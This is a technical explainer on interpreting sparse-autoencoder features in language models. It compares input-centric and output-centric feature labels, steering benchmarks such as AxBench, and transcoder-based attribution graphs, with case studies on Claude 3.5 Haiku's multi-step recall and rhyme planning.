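It is less clear how much the labels helped. Of the 576 revived features, 423 responded to a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and one listed token, while 70 responded to one of the written sentences. A lone word at the start of a text is an unusual input, and with 1,600 attempts per feature, some features would probably have responded to prompts made from random words. The paper doesn't report a comparison with such prompts.

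Geometry also gives a reason to expect success in the residual stream. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, and the encoder and decoder directions of its SAEs are closely aligned. A token that a feature promotes is therefore likely to have an input vector that points along the feature's encoder direction, and feeding the model that token puts the vector directly into the residual stream. A feed-forward SAE takes as input only what its layer adds to the stream, which may be why so few of its "dead" features fired. The experiment shows that many dead features can fire, but it is weaker evidence that their labels describe what would activate them in ordinary text.

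### What the token lists miss

Both labelling methods describe a feature in terms of single tokens, so they do badly with features that don't correspond to words. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text might have no meaningful list of tokens. Even a real concept can be hard to recognise when the list contains fragments of words or words with several meanings. Features also combine, and in Geva and colleagues' 16-layer model, a feed-forward layer's top token matched none of its neurons' top tokens in at least 68% of cases.

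Like any use of the logit lens, projection is weakest in the early layers. In Liu and Deng's results for Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent output tokens, compared with more than half in the last layer. Features that act mainly through later computation can look meaningless when projected, in any layer.

A newer tool, the *Jacobian lens*, deals with part of this problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it finds, for every word, the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. For each layer ℓ, researchers calculate how a small change to the stream at that layer would change the final stream, and average this over many prompts and positions to get a matrix J_ℓ. To describe a feature, one could then replace v_f in the projection with J_ℓ v_f. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is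 the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so that later layers pass the vector on unchanged.

The new lens still works one token at a time, and because it averages over many texts, it can miss an effect that occurs in only a few. It also still works poorly in the earliest layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

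Another weakness is that the labels don't distinguish promotion from suppression. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the explainer the highest and lowest tokens together and don't ask it to separate them, so the label "war" could describe a feature that makes war words more likely or less likely. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the label as an instruction, since it could mean either "mention war" or "don't mention war". It may matter less in practice, because Geva and colleagues found in 2022 that feed-forward layers build their predictions mainly by promoting tokens, though some neurons in the last few layers strongly suppressed the leading token. Keeping the two lists apart would be an easy improvement.

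Finally, large clamps can put the model into states that it never reaches on its own. Most SAE features can't be negative, yet half of the texts in the three-way test come from clamping features to negative values. Matching the KL divergence limits how far the output moves, but it doesn't keep the activations normal. A feature with a weaker effect needs a larger clamp to reach the same divergence, so the weakest features may end up furthest outside their usual range. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried a higher divergence, one feature for buying things made the model repeat "purchase" and write little else.

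A feature's effect can also change in kind as steering gets stronger. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines a feature in a Qwen model whose top examples are disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At half the maximum steering strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At the maximum, the disclaimers disappeared, even though amplifying the feature should have produced more of them. Steering this strong can increase the residual stream's norm to about 1.5 times its normal value. In some settings where the model's vocabulary variety had dropped to a third of normal, the usual automatic checks for loops and odd lengths found no broken text.

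Setting a feature to zero, as Liu and Deng do, avoids most of these problems because zero is the most common value for an SAE feature. But removing a feature only shows what it contributes to texts in which it already fires, and finding those texts requires searching a corpus, which projection was meant to avoid.

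## How often the two descriptions disagree

To measure how far the two kinds of label differ, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made both for about 12,000 features and ran both tests on each label. They sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They also read 100 pairs of labels themselves to see how the two labels in each pair were related.

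### Each label on both tests

Each cell below shows two percentages. The first is the share of labels that passed the input test, which uses new sentences. The second is the share that passed the output test, which uses steered texts and has a 33% pass rate for guessing. The 95% margins of error are roughly one to three points.

| Features | Activating examples | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three, one label | All three, joined |
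|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward SAE | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward SAE | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
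| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAE | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward SAE | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

On the input test, labels from activating examples beat the better of the two output-centric methods by 6.5 to 33 points for every type of feature. On the output test, the better output-centric method leads by at most 9 points, and in the residual streams of Llama and GPT-2 small there is practically no difference. In Llama's residual stream, projection does almost 8 points worse than activating examples. The paper says each kind of label wins on its own test, often by up to 15 to 30 points, but only the input test has margins that large.

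Corrected for guessing, the output scores of 36.9% and 45.8% for the Llama neurons mean that the judge recognised the right texts for only about 5% and 19% of neurons, a big relative improvement from a very low base. For Gemma's feed-forward features, labels from activating examples hardly beat chance, and token change reaches only 40.3%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes their features harder to steer. A low score for these features may therefore reflect weak steering more than a poor label.

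The input scores also mean different things for SAE features and neurons. An SAE feature is at zero on most text, so a useless label usually produces ten sentences that all score zero and fails. A neuron is rarely at exactly zero, so a useless label would pass about half the time by chance. This probably explains why labels for neurons score so much higher than labels for SAE features.

Combining the methods usually gives the best label. A single label that the explainer writes from all three methods' raw data tends to do better on the input test, while joining the three finished labels together tends to do better on the output test. Adding projected tokens to the activating examples raised the input score for Gemma's residual features from 56.6% to 66.9%, which suggests that what a feature promotes is informative about what activates it.

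However, the same addition raised the score for GPT-2's feed-forward features from 39.7% to 51.2%, though labels made from projected tokens alone passed only 6.3% of the time there. Such uninformative lists seem unlikely to explain so large a gain. Some of it may come from the combined labels' different prompt and greater length rather than from combining inputs and outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a more detailed label gives the sentence-writer more chances to hit an activating token.

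Activating examples add little on the output test. For Gemma's residual features, projection and token change together reach 63.0%, against 64.9% with activating examples included. On the input test, the pair comes within 3.5 points of activating examples for the same features, so the researchers propose it as a substitute that needs less computation. The gap on that test is 26 points in Gemma's feed-forward layers, so the substitute works only for some types of feature.

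Six graduate students rated labels for 100 Gemma features. Their ratings broadly agreed with the automatic tests, although they rated projection's descriptions of the outputs somewhat lower than the judge did.

### Four ways for a pair of labels to relate

Two labels can do equally well on a test and still mean different things, so it helps to read them side by side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, half from feed-forward layers and half from the residual stream. They compared the label from activating examples with the label from projection and sorted the pairs into four groups:

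| Relation | Share | Label from activating examples | Label from projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Storytelling genres, especially horror, drama and fantasy | Storytelling genres, especially horror, drama and suspense |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| More abstract on the output side | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
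| Unrelated | 13% | Notable locations, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The complementary example is the feature that fires on "Election" and promotes "year". The business-and-war feature is another of this kind.

How often the labels disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. The labels aren't the same in 59% of pairs, name different things in 36% (the complementary and unrelated groups), and have no visible connection in 13%. These shares are rough because they come from only 100 features. For example, the share of pairs with the same labels, 41% in this sample, could easily be anywhere from 31% to 51% in the SAEs as a whole.

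The sample is also limited to labels that passed both the input and the output test. This probably excluded many of the worst mismatches, because a label for a feature's inputs is less likely to pass the output test if the feature promotes something unrelated.

The boundaries between the groups are debatable too. "Birdwatching and ornithology" doesn't seem clearly more abstract than "bird species and wildlife activities", and one could call that pair similar. The unrelated example may be partly a labelling error, because the token-change label for the same feature is about the term "general". The explainer may have given a philosophical label to a list of words merely related to "general". A person reading the two labels can't easily tell whether the feature does two unrelated things or one of the labels is bad.

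### Scoring features by their tokens

Arad and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing tokens directly. They project a feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary, take the 20 highest-ranking tokens as a list ℓ, and define two scores that both start from this list.

For the *input score*, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and take the token in each sentence where it fires most. These tokens form T, and the score is the share of them that are on the list:

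S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

Repeated tokens seem to count each time, so 37 matches in 45 sentences would give 0.822.

For the *output score*, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the strongest feature activation on that prompt. They then find ℓ*, the token on the list that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

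P = (1 − r(ℓ*)/|V|) · p(ℓ*)

S_out = P(steered) − P(normal)

The rank has little effect in practice. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the formula lowers the probability of even a token ranked 1,000th by only 0.4%. The output score is therefore close to the probability that the steered model gives the most likely token on the list, minus that probability before steering.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 residual-stream features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B (2,600 features) and 9B (4,200 features). In the first half of the network, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses, and in the layers between, both scores are low. Most features score close to zero on at least one of the two, and only a few score high on both.

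A feature in layer 8 of the 2B model shows the early pattern. Its top projected tokens are all forms of "primary", and it fires on that word, so its input score is 0.822, but its output score is only 0.000005. At moderate strength, the model continued "She saw a" with text about a teacher responsible for teaching her son, and at high strength it mostly repeated "school". The "hair" feature, in layer 22, shows the late pattern. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.808, and at a suitable strength the model produced the fluent sentence about messy hair.

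### What the scores measure

The input score is high only if the tokens that activate a feature also appear in its projection. The feature that fires on "Election" and promotes "week" would score about zero, even though its trigger is clear and easy to describe. The formulas therefore measure something narrower than the names "input feature" and "output feature" suggest, which is that one kind detects things and the other does things.

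The input score is more accurately read as a measure of how well a feature's two token lists agree. By this measure, the lists tend to match in early layers and differ in later ones.

Even the early agreement may simply result from Gemma's use of the same matrix for input and output tokens. In the first few layers, the residual stream is still mostly the current token's input vector, so a feature that detects "primary" will have a decoder direction close to the vector for "primary". Projecting that direction onto the vocabulary returns "primary", whether or not the feature makes the model write the word. In a model with two separate matrices, an equally good detector could have a low input score. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma models, so their results don't show how much of the pattern comes from the shared matrix.

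The output score has the opposite limitation, because it measures only a feature's effect on the projected tokens. A feature that made the model switch to French or become more cautious, through computation in later layers, could score zero. The "primary" feature does have a describable effect, since at high strength the model writes as if the previous word had been "primary".

Another feature, in layer 18, has "contact" as its top projected token. When Arad and colleagues steered it, the model kept writing "lenses", as if continuing from "contact". This is much like writing "school" after "primary", but "lenses" is among the feature's 20 projected tokens, and the feature's output score is 0.215. If the list had been slightly shorter, the feature could have had no measured output and not counted as an output feature.

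The "contact" feature also has a high input score, 0.867, which makes it one of the rare hybrids. Other hybrids behave in the same way. A feature for "long" produced "term", one for "missions" produced "statement", and one for "have" produced "been". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern using *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

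PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

They calculated it for the word that steering produced and the feature's top projected token. It was clearly higher for features with high input scores than for features with only a high output score. For the second group it was negative on average, because those features tend to produce the projected token itself, and a word seldom directly follows itself in ordinary text. The comparison uses only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but it fits the examples well.

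This also suggests why hybrids are rare. A feature that fires on "hair" and promotes "hair" as the next word would usually predict badly, because people don't often write "hair hair". A network trained to predict text is likely to learn features that fire on one word and promote a different one, which by definition have an input score near zero. The rarity of hybrids is therefore weak evidence that features specialise in either detecting or acting, since many "output features" may detect something just as specific as "input features" do.

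### Steering on AxBench

The output score was designed for choosing features to steer, so it should be judged partly by how well it does that. In a first test, Arad and colleagues steered features on 50 opening phrases and counted how many of each feature's 20 projected tokens appeared in the continuation. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing features at random made no real difference to the average. But this test counts the same tokens that the output score uses, and the 50 phrases include "In my experience," which is the prompt used to compute the score. The test mostly shows that an effect on one prompt carries over to others.

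A benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, is more independent. It tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero for concept, instruction or fluency makes the whole score zero. In one example from *Steering LLMs?*, a Gemma model with an "alcohol" feature turned up was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. In another example, with a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide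 to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

AxBench takes its concepts from the published labels of Gemma's SAE features, and these labels are input-centric. If the business-and-war feature were in the benchmark under the label "business competition", successful steering towards war would get no credit. When Wu and colleagues found that SAEs steered worse than much simpler methods, they were therefore measuring both how well the features steer and how well their input-centric labels predict the effect of steering.

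Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the benchmark on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, then filtered the features by output score, using several minimum scores. Their results appear below with some of the scores Wu and colleagues published. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each concept. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a single direction from labelled examples. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

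| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (published) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (published) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (published) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means (published) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE (published) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
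| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from selecting features, based on comparing their filtered results with the published ones. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, the unfiltered rerun had already achieved three quarters of the total gain over the published score.

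They suggest that the unfiltered scores differ because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Their setup also differs in using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and in taking many instructions from other datasets, including one of school mathematics problems. The published scores for other methods come from the original setup, so the scores for filtered SAEs (0.470) and ReFT-r1 (0.401), for example, aren't directly comparable.

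Filtering also means that the SAE score at the highest threshold covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods were scored on all of them. A fairer comparison would score the other methods on the same reduced set, or give the SAE a zero for each concept filtered out. As the threshold increases, the results at layer 20 also fall from 0.373 to 0.338 and then rise to 0.546. This looks like noise from a shrinking sample, but the results table doesn't include the number of concepts left at each threshold.

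Even so, filtering helped at both layers in the same rerun, which is evidence that the output score captures something useful. The improvement also shows that the two kinds of description agree more than the token scores suggest. A feature can only do well on AxBench if steering it produces the concept in its input-centric label. Features with high output scores mostly have input scores near zero, yet many of them must have promoted roughly what their labels described. The tokens that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes can be different words on the same subject, such as bird names and birdwatching terms.

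### Better labels, or better selection?

*Steering LLMs?* provides evidence that good input-side data can be very useful for labeling features. Its method uses posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". The pipeline tests how well each SAE feature predicts each tag. A feature predicts a tag if it fires on more than a certain share of the tokens in a post. The match score combines how often those predictions are right with how many of the tagged posts the feature identifies. The pipeline drops features with output scores below 0.001 and keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

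On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with features chosen this way scored about the same as the published LoRA result. When the researchers left out the output-score filter, performance fell only modestly. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both had their original published labels, so the pipeline improved the choice of features as well as their labels.

This is somewhat at odds with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations have little predictive power for finding features that steer well. The results may differ because the kinds of feature differ. A tag describes the subject of a whole post, and text about baseball contains many words about baseball, so a feature that helps a model predict such text would naturally both fire on the subject and promote it. The "primary" feature responds to a single word, which is usually followed by different words.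 Input-centric labels may therefore predict effects well for broad topics but poorly for individual words.

The result has limits. Prompting still did better, and it improved with the new labels too, perhaps because one-word tags are easier to work into an answer. The published LoRA score was based on different concepts. The researchers also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well. But the judge may have been too strict at times. With an "ornithology" feature turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

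Many steering methods ignore labels and pick the features whose activations differ most between texts that show the desired behaviour and texts that don't. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four such methods on changing a model's sentiment, making it less toxic, and controlling how it handles conflicting knowledge. As the number of features increased from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, so the features selected this way did not always help.

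They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random draw from those ranked 51st to 150th, repeating this 32 times. Some of the 32 resulting sets did better than the original top 100. This shows that the ranking isn't optimal, but it's only weak evidence that the ranking is poor, since the best of 32 draws would probably beat a decent ranking by luck.

Liu and colleagues blame *feature splitting*, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features may rank low even though they would steer as well as the ones that fire often and rank highly. They therefore add features whose decoder directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones. Across two models, three tasks and four methods, this raised the success rate in every case, but by a median of only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for reducing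 toxicity in Llama 2 7B. These small gains suggest that leaving out similar features is not the main reason why activation statistics are a poor way to choose features for steering.

The selected features suggest another reason. When one of the methods was used to find features for reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, the top five included features labelled as strong frustration and vulgar sexual language, but also medical test results and creativity in art and design. Either the last two labels are poor, or those features activate differently on toxic and harmless text for some incidental reason.

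*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measures the gap between activation statistics and effects more directly. When the researchers chose the features with the largest activation-based scores, those scores were typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect of steering. In the four settings they tested, the score also wrongly predicted whether steering would increase or decrease the outcome in 21% to 50% of cases, where 50% is no better than chance. An attribution score got the direction right in all 380 cases and the size almost exactly right. So a feature's effects can be quite predictable even when its activation statistics predict them poorly.

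*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next tokens, whichever tokens those are, so its method doesn't depend on projected tokens. Features selected this way steered better than those selected by the output score in all three models tested, which fits the worry that a fixed list of 20 tokens misses some useful features.

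Other researchers try to predict a feature's behaviour from its weights. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the arrangement of decoder directions predicts how strongly one has to steer. In its main illustration, a feature with many close neighbours changes the model's refusals at a much lower strength than an isolated one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that side effects can also be predicted, from properties such as decoder geometry and how often features fire together. But the best predictor varies between models and sparse autoencoders, so there doesn't seem to be a general rule yet.

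The same intervention on a feature can change the output in different ways in different contexts, but all of these comparisons treat the feature as having a single effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes three groups of features: those whose effects stay much the same across contexts, those whose effects vary in a structured way, and those whose effects are too diffuse to summarise. An output-centric label is most informative for the first group. No single label would be right for a feature with diffuse effects, so a mismatch with its input-centric label would tell us very little.

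## Features that act on later computation before they act on words

Features in Gemma's middle layers tend to score low on both of Arad and colleagues' token-based tests, but they may still strongly affect the model's answer. Later layers use what a feature adds to the residual stream, so a feature can change the answer by activating the right later features, without directly promoting any particular word.

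### Direct and indirect effects

Making a feature stronger can change a token's logit in two ways. The *direct effect* is the feature's decoder direction multiplied by the token's vector in the unembedding, which is all that vocabulary projection measures. The *indirect effect* comes from later features that the first one switches on or off, and which then change the logit themselves. For a small change Δa_i in the strength of feature i, and leaving out attention and normalisation, the total is

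Δlogit_w ≈ Δa_i [e_w · v_i + Σ_j g_j (k_j · v_i)(e_w · v_j) + …]

As before, k and v are a feature's encoder and decoder directions, and e_w is the token's unembedding vector. The sum runs over later features j, and g_j is 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise. The dots stand for longer chains, in which feature j acts on a third feature and so on.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vector for "Austin" is (1, 0). A "Texas" feature has the decoder direction (0, 2), so it has no direct effect on "Austin". A later feature has the encoder direction (0, 1), a bias of −1 and the decoder direction (3, 0). At strength 2, the "Texas" feature adds (0, 4) to the stream. The later feature then fires at strength 4 − 1 = 3 and adds (9, 0), which raises the logit of "Austin" by 9. This multiplies the probability of "Austin" by about 8,100 relative to tokens whose logits don't change, even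 though projecting the "Texas" feature would give "Austin" a score of zero.

The formula gives an effect of 2 × 3 = 6 per unit of strength, which is right for small changes. It predicts that removing the "Texas" feature would lower the logit by 12, but the logit falls by only 9, because the later feature stops firing once "Texas" falls to a strength of ½.

If the later feature's bias is −5 instead, "Texas" alone no longer activates it. If a "capital" feature adds (0, 3) as well, the later feature fires at strength 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 and raises the logit by 6. Neither feature promotes "Austin" without the other, so the indirect effect of "Texas" depends on the rest of the text. The Jacobian lens averages such effects over many texts. To see the individual steps, researchers have to trace them one text at a time.

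### Replacing neurons with features

Tracing the steps between SAE features is hard because the neurons of the feed-forward layers lie between them, and the neurons' response to a change depends on everything else in the stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, deal with this by using a *transcoder*. An SAE reconstructs the vector it reads, whereas a transcoder reads the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output, again using a few features from a large set. The transcoder replaces the neurons, so an earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same token is simply

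a_i (v_i · k_j)

The strength a_i depends on the text, but the product in brackets depends only on the weights. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each type, the researchers could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, so transcoder features don't seem harder to understand.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of every feed-forward layer from there on:

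a^ℓ = σ(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's feed-forward part. Each feature has one encoder direction and a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. Training penalises prediction errors and having many features active at once.

The cross-layer design makes the chains shorter. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. However, the ordinary version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, and this interaction is missing from the cross-layer version. If the model works that way, the cross-layer version is simpler but less accurate.

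### Building and checking an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how features affect each other and the output on a single prompt. Researchers run the model on the prompt and replace its feed-forward layers with transcoder features. The features only approximate the layers, so they add the difference back as fixed error terms, which makes the output match the original exactly.

They also keep the attention patterns, which control how much information moves between token positions, fixed at their values from the original run. They do the same for the numbers by which the model divides the stream when normalising it. Every route from one feature to the next is then linear.

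The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where w_{s→t} adds up every route from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction that doesn't pass through another feature. In the last version of the "Austin" example, the later feature would have an incoming edge of 4 from "Texas" and one of 3 from "capital". A direct edge to an output token covers slightly more than the direct effect defined above, because it includes what the attention heads carry to other positions.

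To measure how much a node matters through all paths, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The term A² covers paths with two edges, A³ covers paths with three, and so on. Because the signs are gone, B measures how much a feature matters but not whether it promotes or suppresses the output. The researchers remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of all nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

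Ameisen and colleagues tested this measure by removing every feature in turn on 20 prompts. Total influence best predicted the change in the model's output, followed by the direct edges and then the strength of the feature. This is decent evidence that indirect effects matter in general, not only in a few well-chosen examples.

A graph describes the version of the model with the replaced layers, so researchers have to check it against the original. They change a group of features in the original model, often by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength, and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Because they fix the feed-forward outputs in advance up to a chosen layer, the effect of one feature on the next within that range almost has to match the graph. The real test is whether the graph also correctly predicts the effects on features further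 along and on the output.

In the graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. In an 18-layer test model, changes to the original and the replacement had effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore have better evidence for short chains than for long ones.

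### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed one of the prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin" at 98% probability.

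In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features about Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both raise the logit of "Austin", directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" group directly, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a remembered association.

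Neither kind of label would have been enough to sort these features. One "say Austin" feature fires on landmarks in central Texas, so someone looking only at its inputs would probably group it with the Texas features. Another feature promotes the capitals of countries but fires most strongly on lists of US states and their capitals. A third feature's top output tokens seem unrelated to each other, but it often fires just before the name of a country's capital. The researchers put the last two in the "say a capital" group after considering their inputs, their outputs and their place in the graph.

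What activates a feature and what it promotes can even suggest opposite labels. Lindsey and colleagues found a late-layer feature that usually fires just before "Austin" but lowers the logit for "Austin". They suspect, but aren't sure, that such features regulate how confident the model is.

When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the most likely next word was "Texas" (76%). When they suppressed the Dallas features, which also silenced the Texas features, the model still gave state capitals, but they were Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). The state features therefore seem to determine which place the answer is about, and the "say a capital" features seem to determine what kind of name to give.

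The researchers also suppressed the Texas features and activated features for other places, which they had found using similar prompts. All five swaps reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* produced the right capital:

| Features replacing "Texas" | Strength multiplier | Likeliest answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
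| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the state features to look up the capital. If it relied only on a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", changing the state features partway through wouldn't produce the matching capital. The places that aren't US states needed much stronger interventions, perhaps because their features fit less well into a computation about states.

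The output-centric label for the Texas features would be "Austin" in this prompt. In a question about the state's largest city, the same features would presumably help promote "Houston". They provide the same information to later features in both cases.

The pathway doesn't seem to be unique to Claude. In a joint project between five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found the same path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, again alongside shortcuts.

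### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the second case, a feature affects a word several tokens later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

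These seem to be ordinary features for the two words, and they also fire when the model reads those words. Describing them by their inputs would give "the word rabbit", but that word wasn't in the text when they fired here. They also didn't make the model write "rabbit" next, since the next word was "His".

The researchers first kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and changed only the features on the newline. Suppressing the "rabbit" features reduced the probability of ending with "rabbit" from 81% to 2% and raised the probability of "habit" to 95%. When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", the most likely endings were "green", "gremlin green" and "rat's green". In the last two, the model added a word that made the planned ending fit a little better. Steering towards "green" worked only at the newline.

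The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features that usually fire before comparisons. With the "rabbit" features suppressed from the newline on, the model finished "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features therefore indirectly raised the probability of "like", which someone reading a list of words related to rabbits wouldn't expect.

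To test how general this was, the researchers activated the "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the planned word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green", although this no longer rhymed. One example they present as a success for "rabbit" ends with "hare", so they either counted close matches or misplaced the example.

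The 70% figure measures how often the researchers could impose a plan, not how often the model makes one. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, study a shorter-range example that separates direct from indirect effects more cleanly. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". In Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. When the model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely.

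The "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly, if their decoder directions pointed towards it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing these features while freezing all the others, which blocks the indirect route. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the features now made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. Most of the "accountant" features' useful influence therefore went through later features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

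Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation causes both the later word and a context that suits it. By this standard, even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead in couplets, although they often identified a rhyme early. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of planning even in the smallest models it covers. Steering the rhyme worked at the last word of the first line in every model but at the newline only in some, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so the location of a plan varies between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from those where replacing the activations changes it. These findings leave open whether a planned word counts as a goal.

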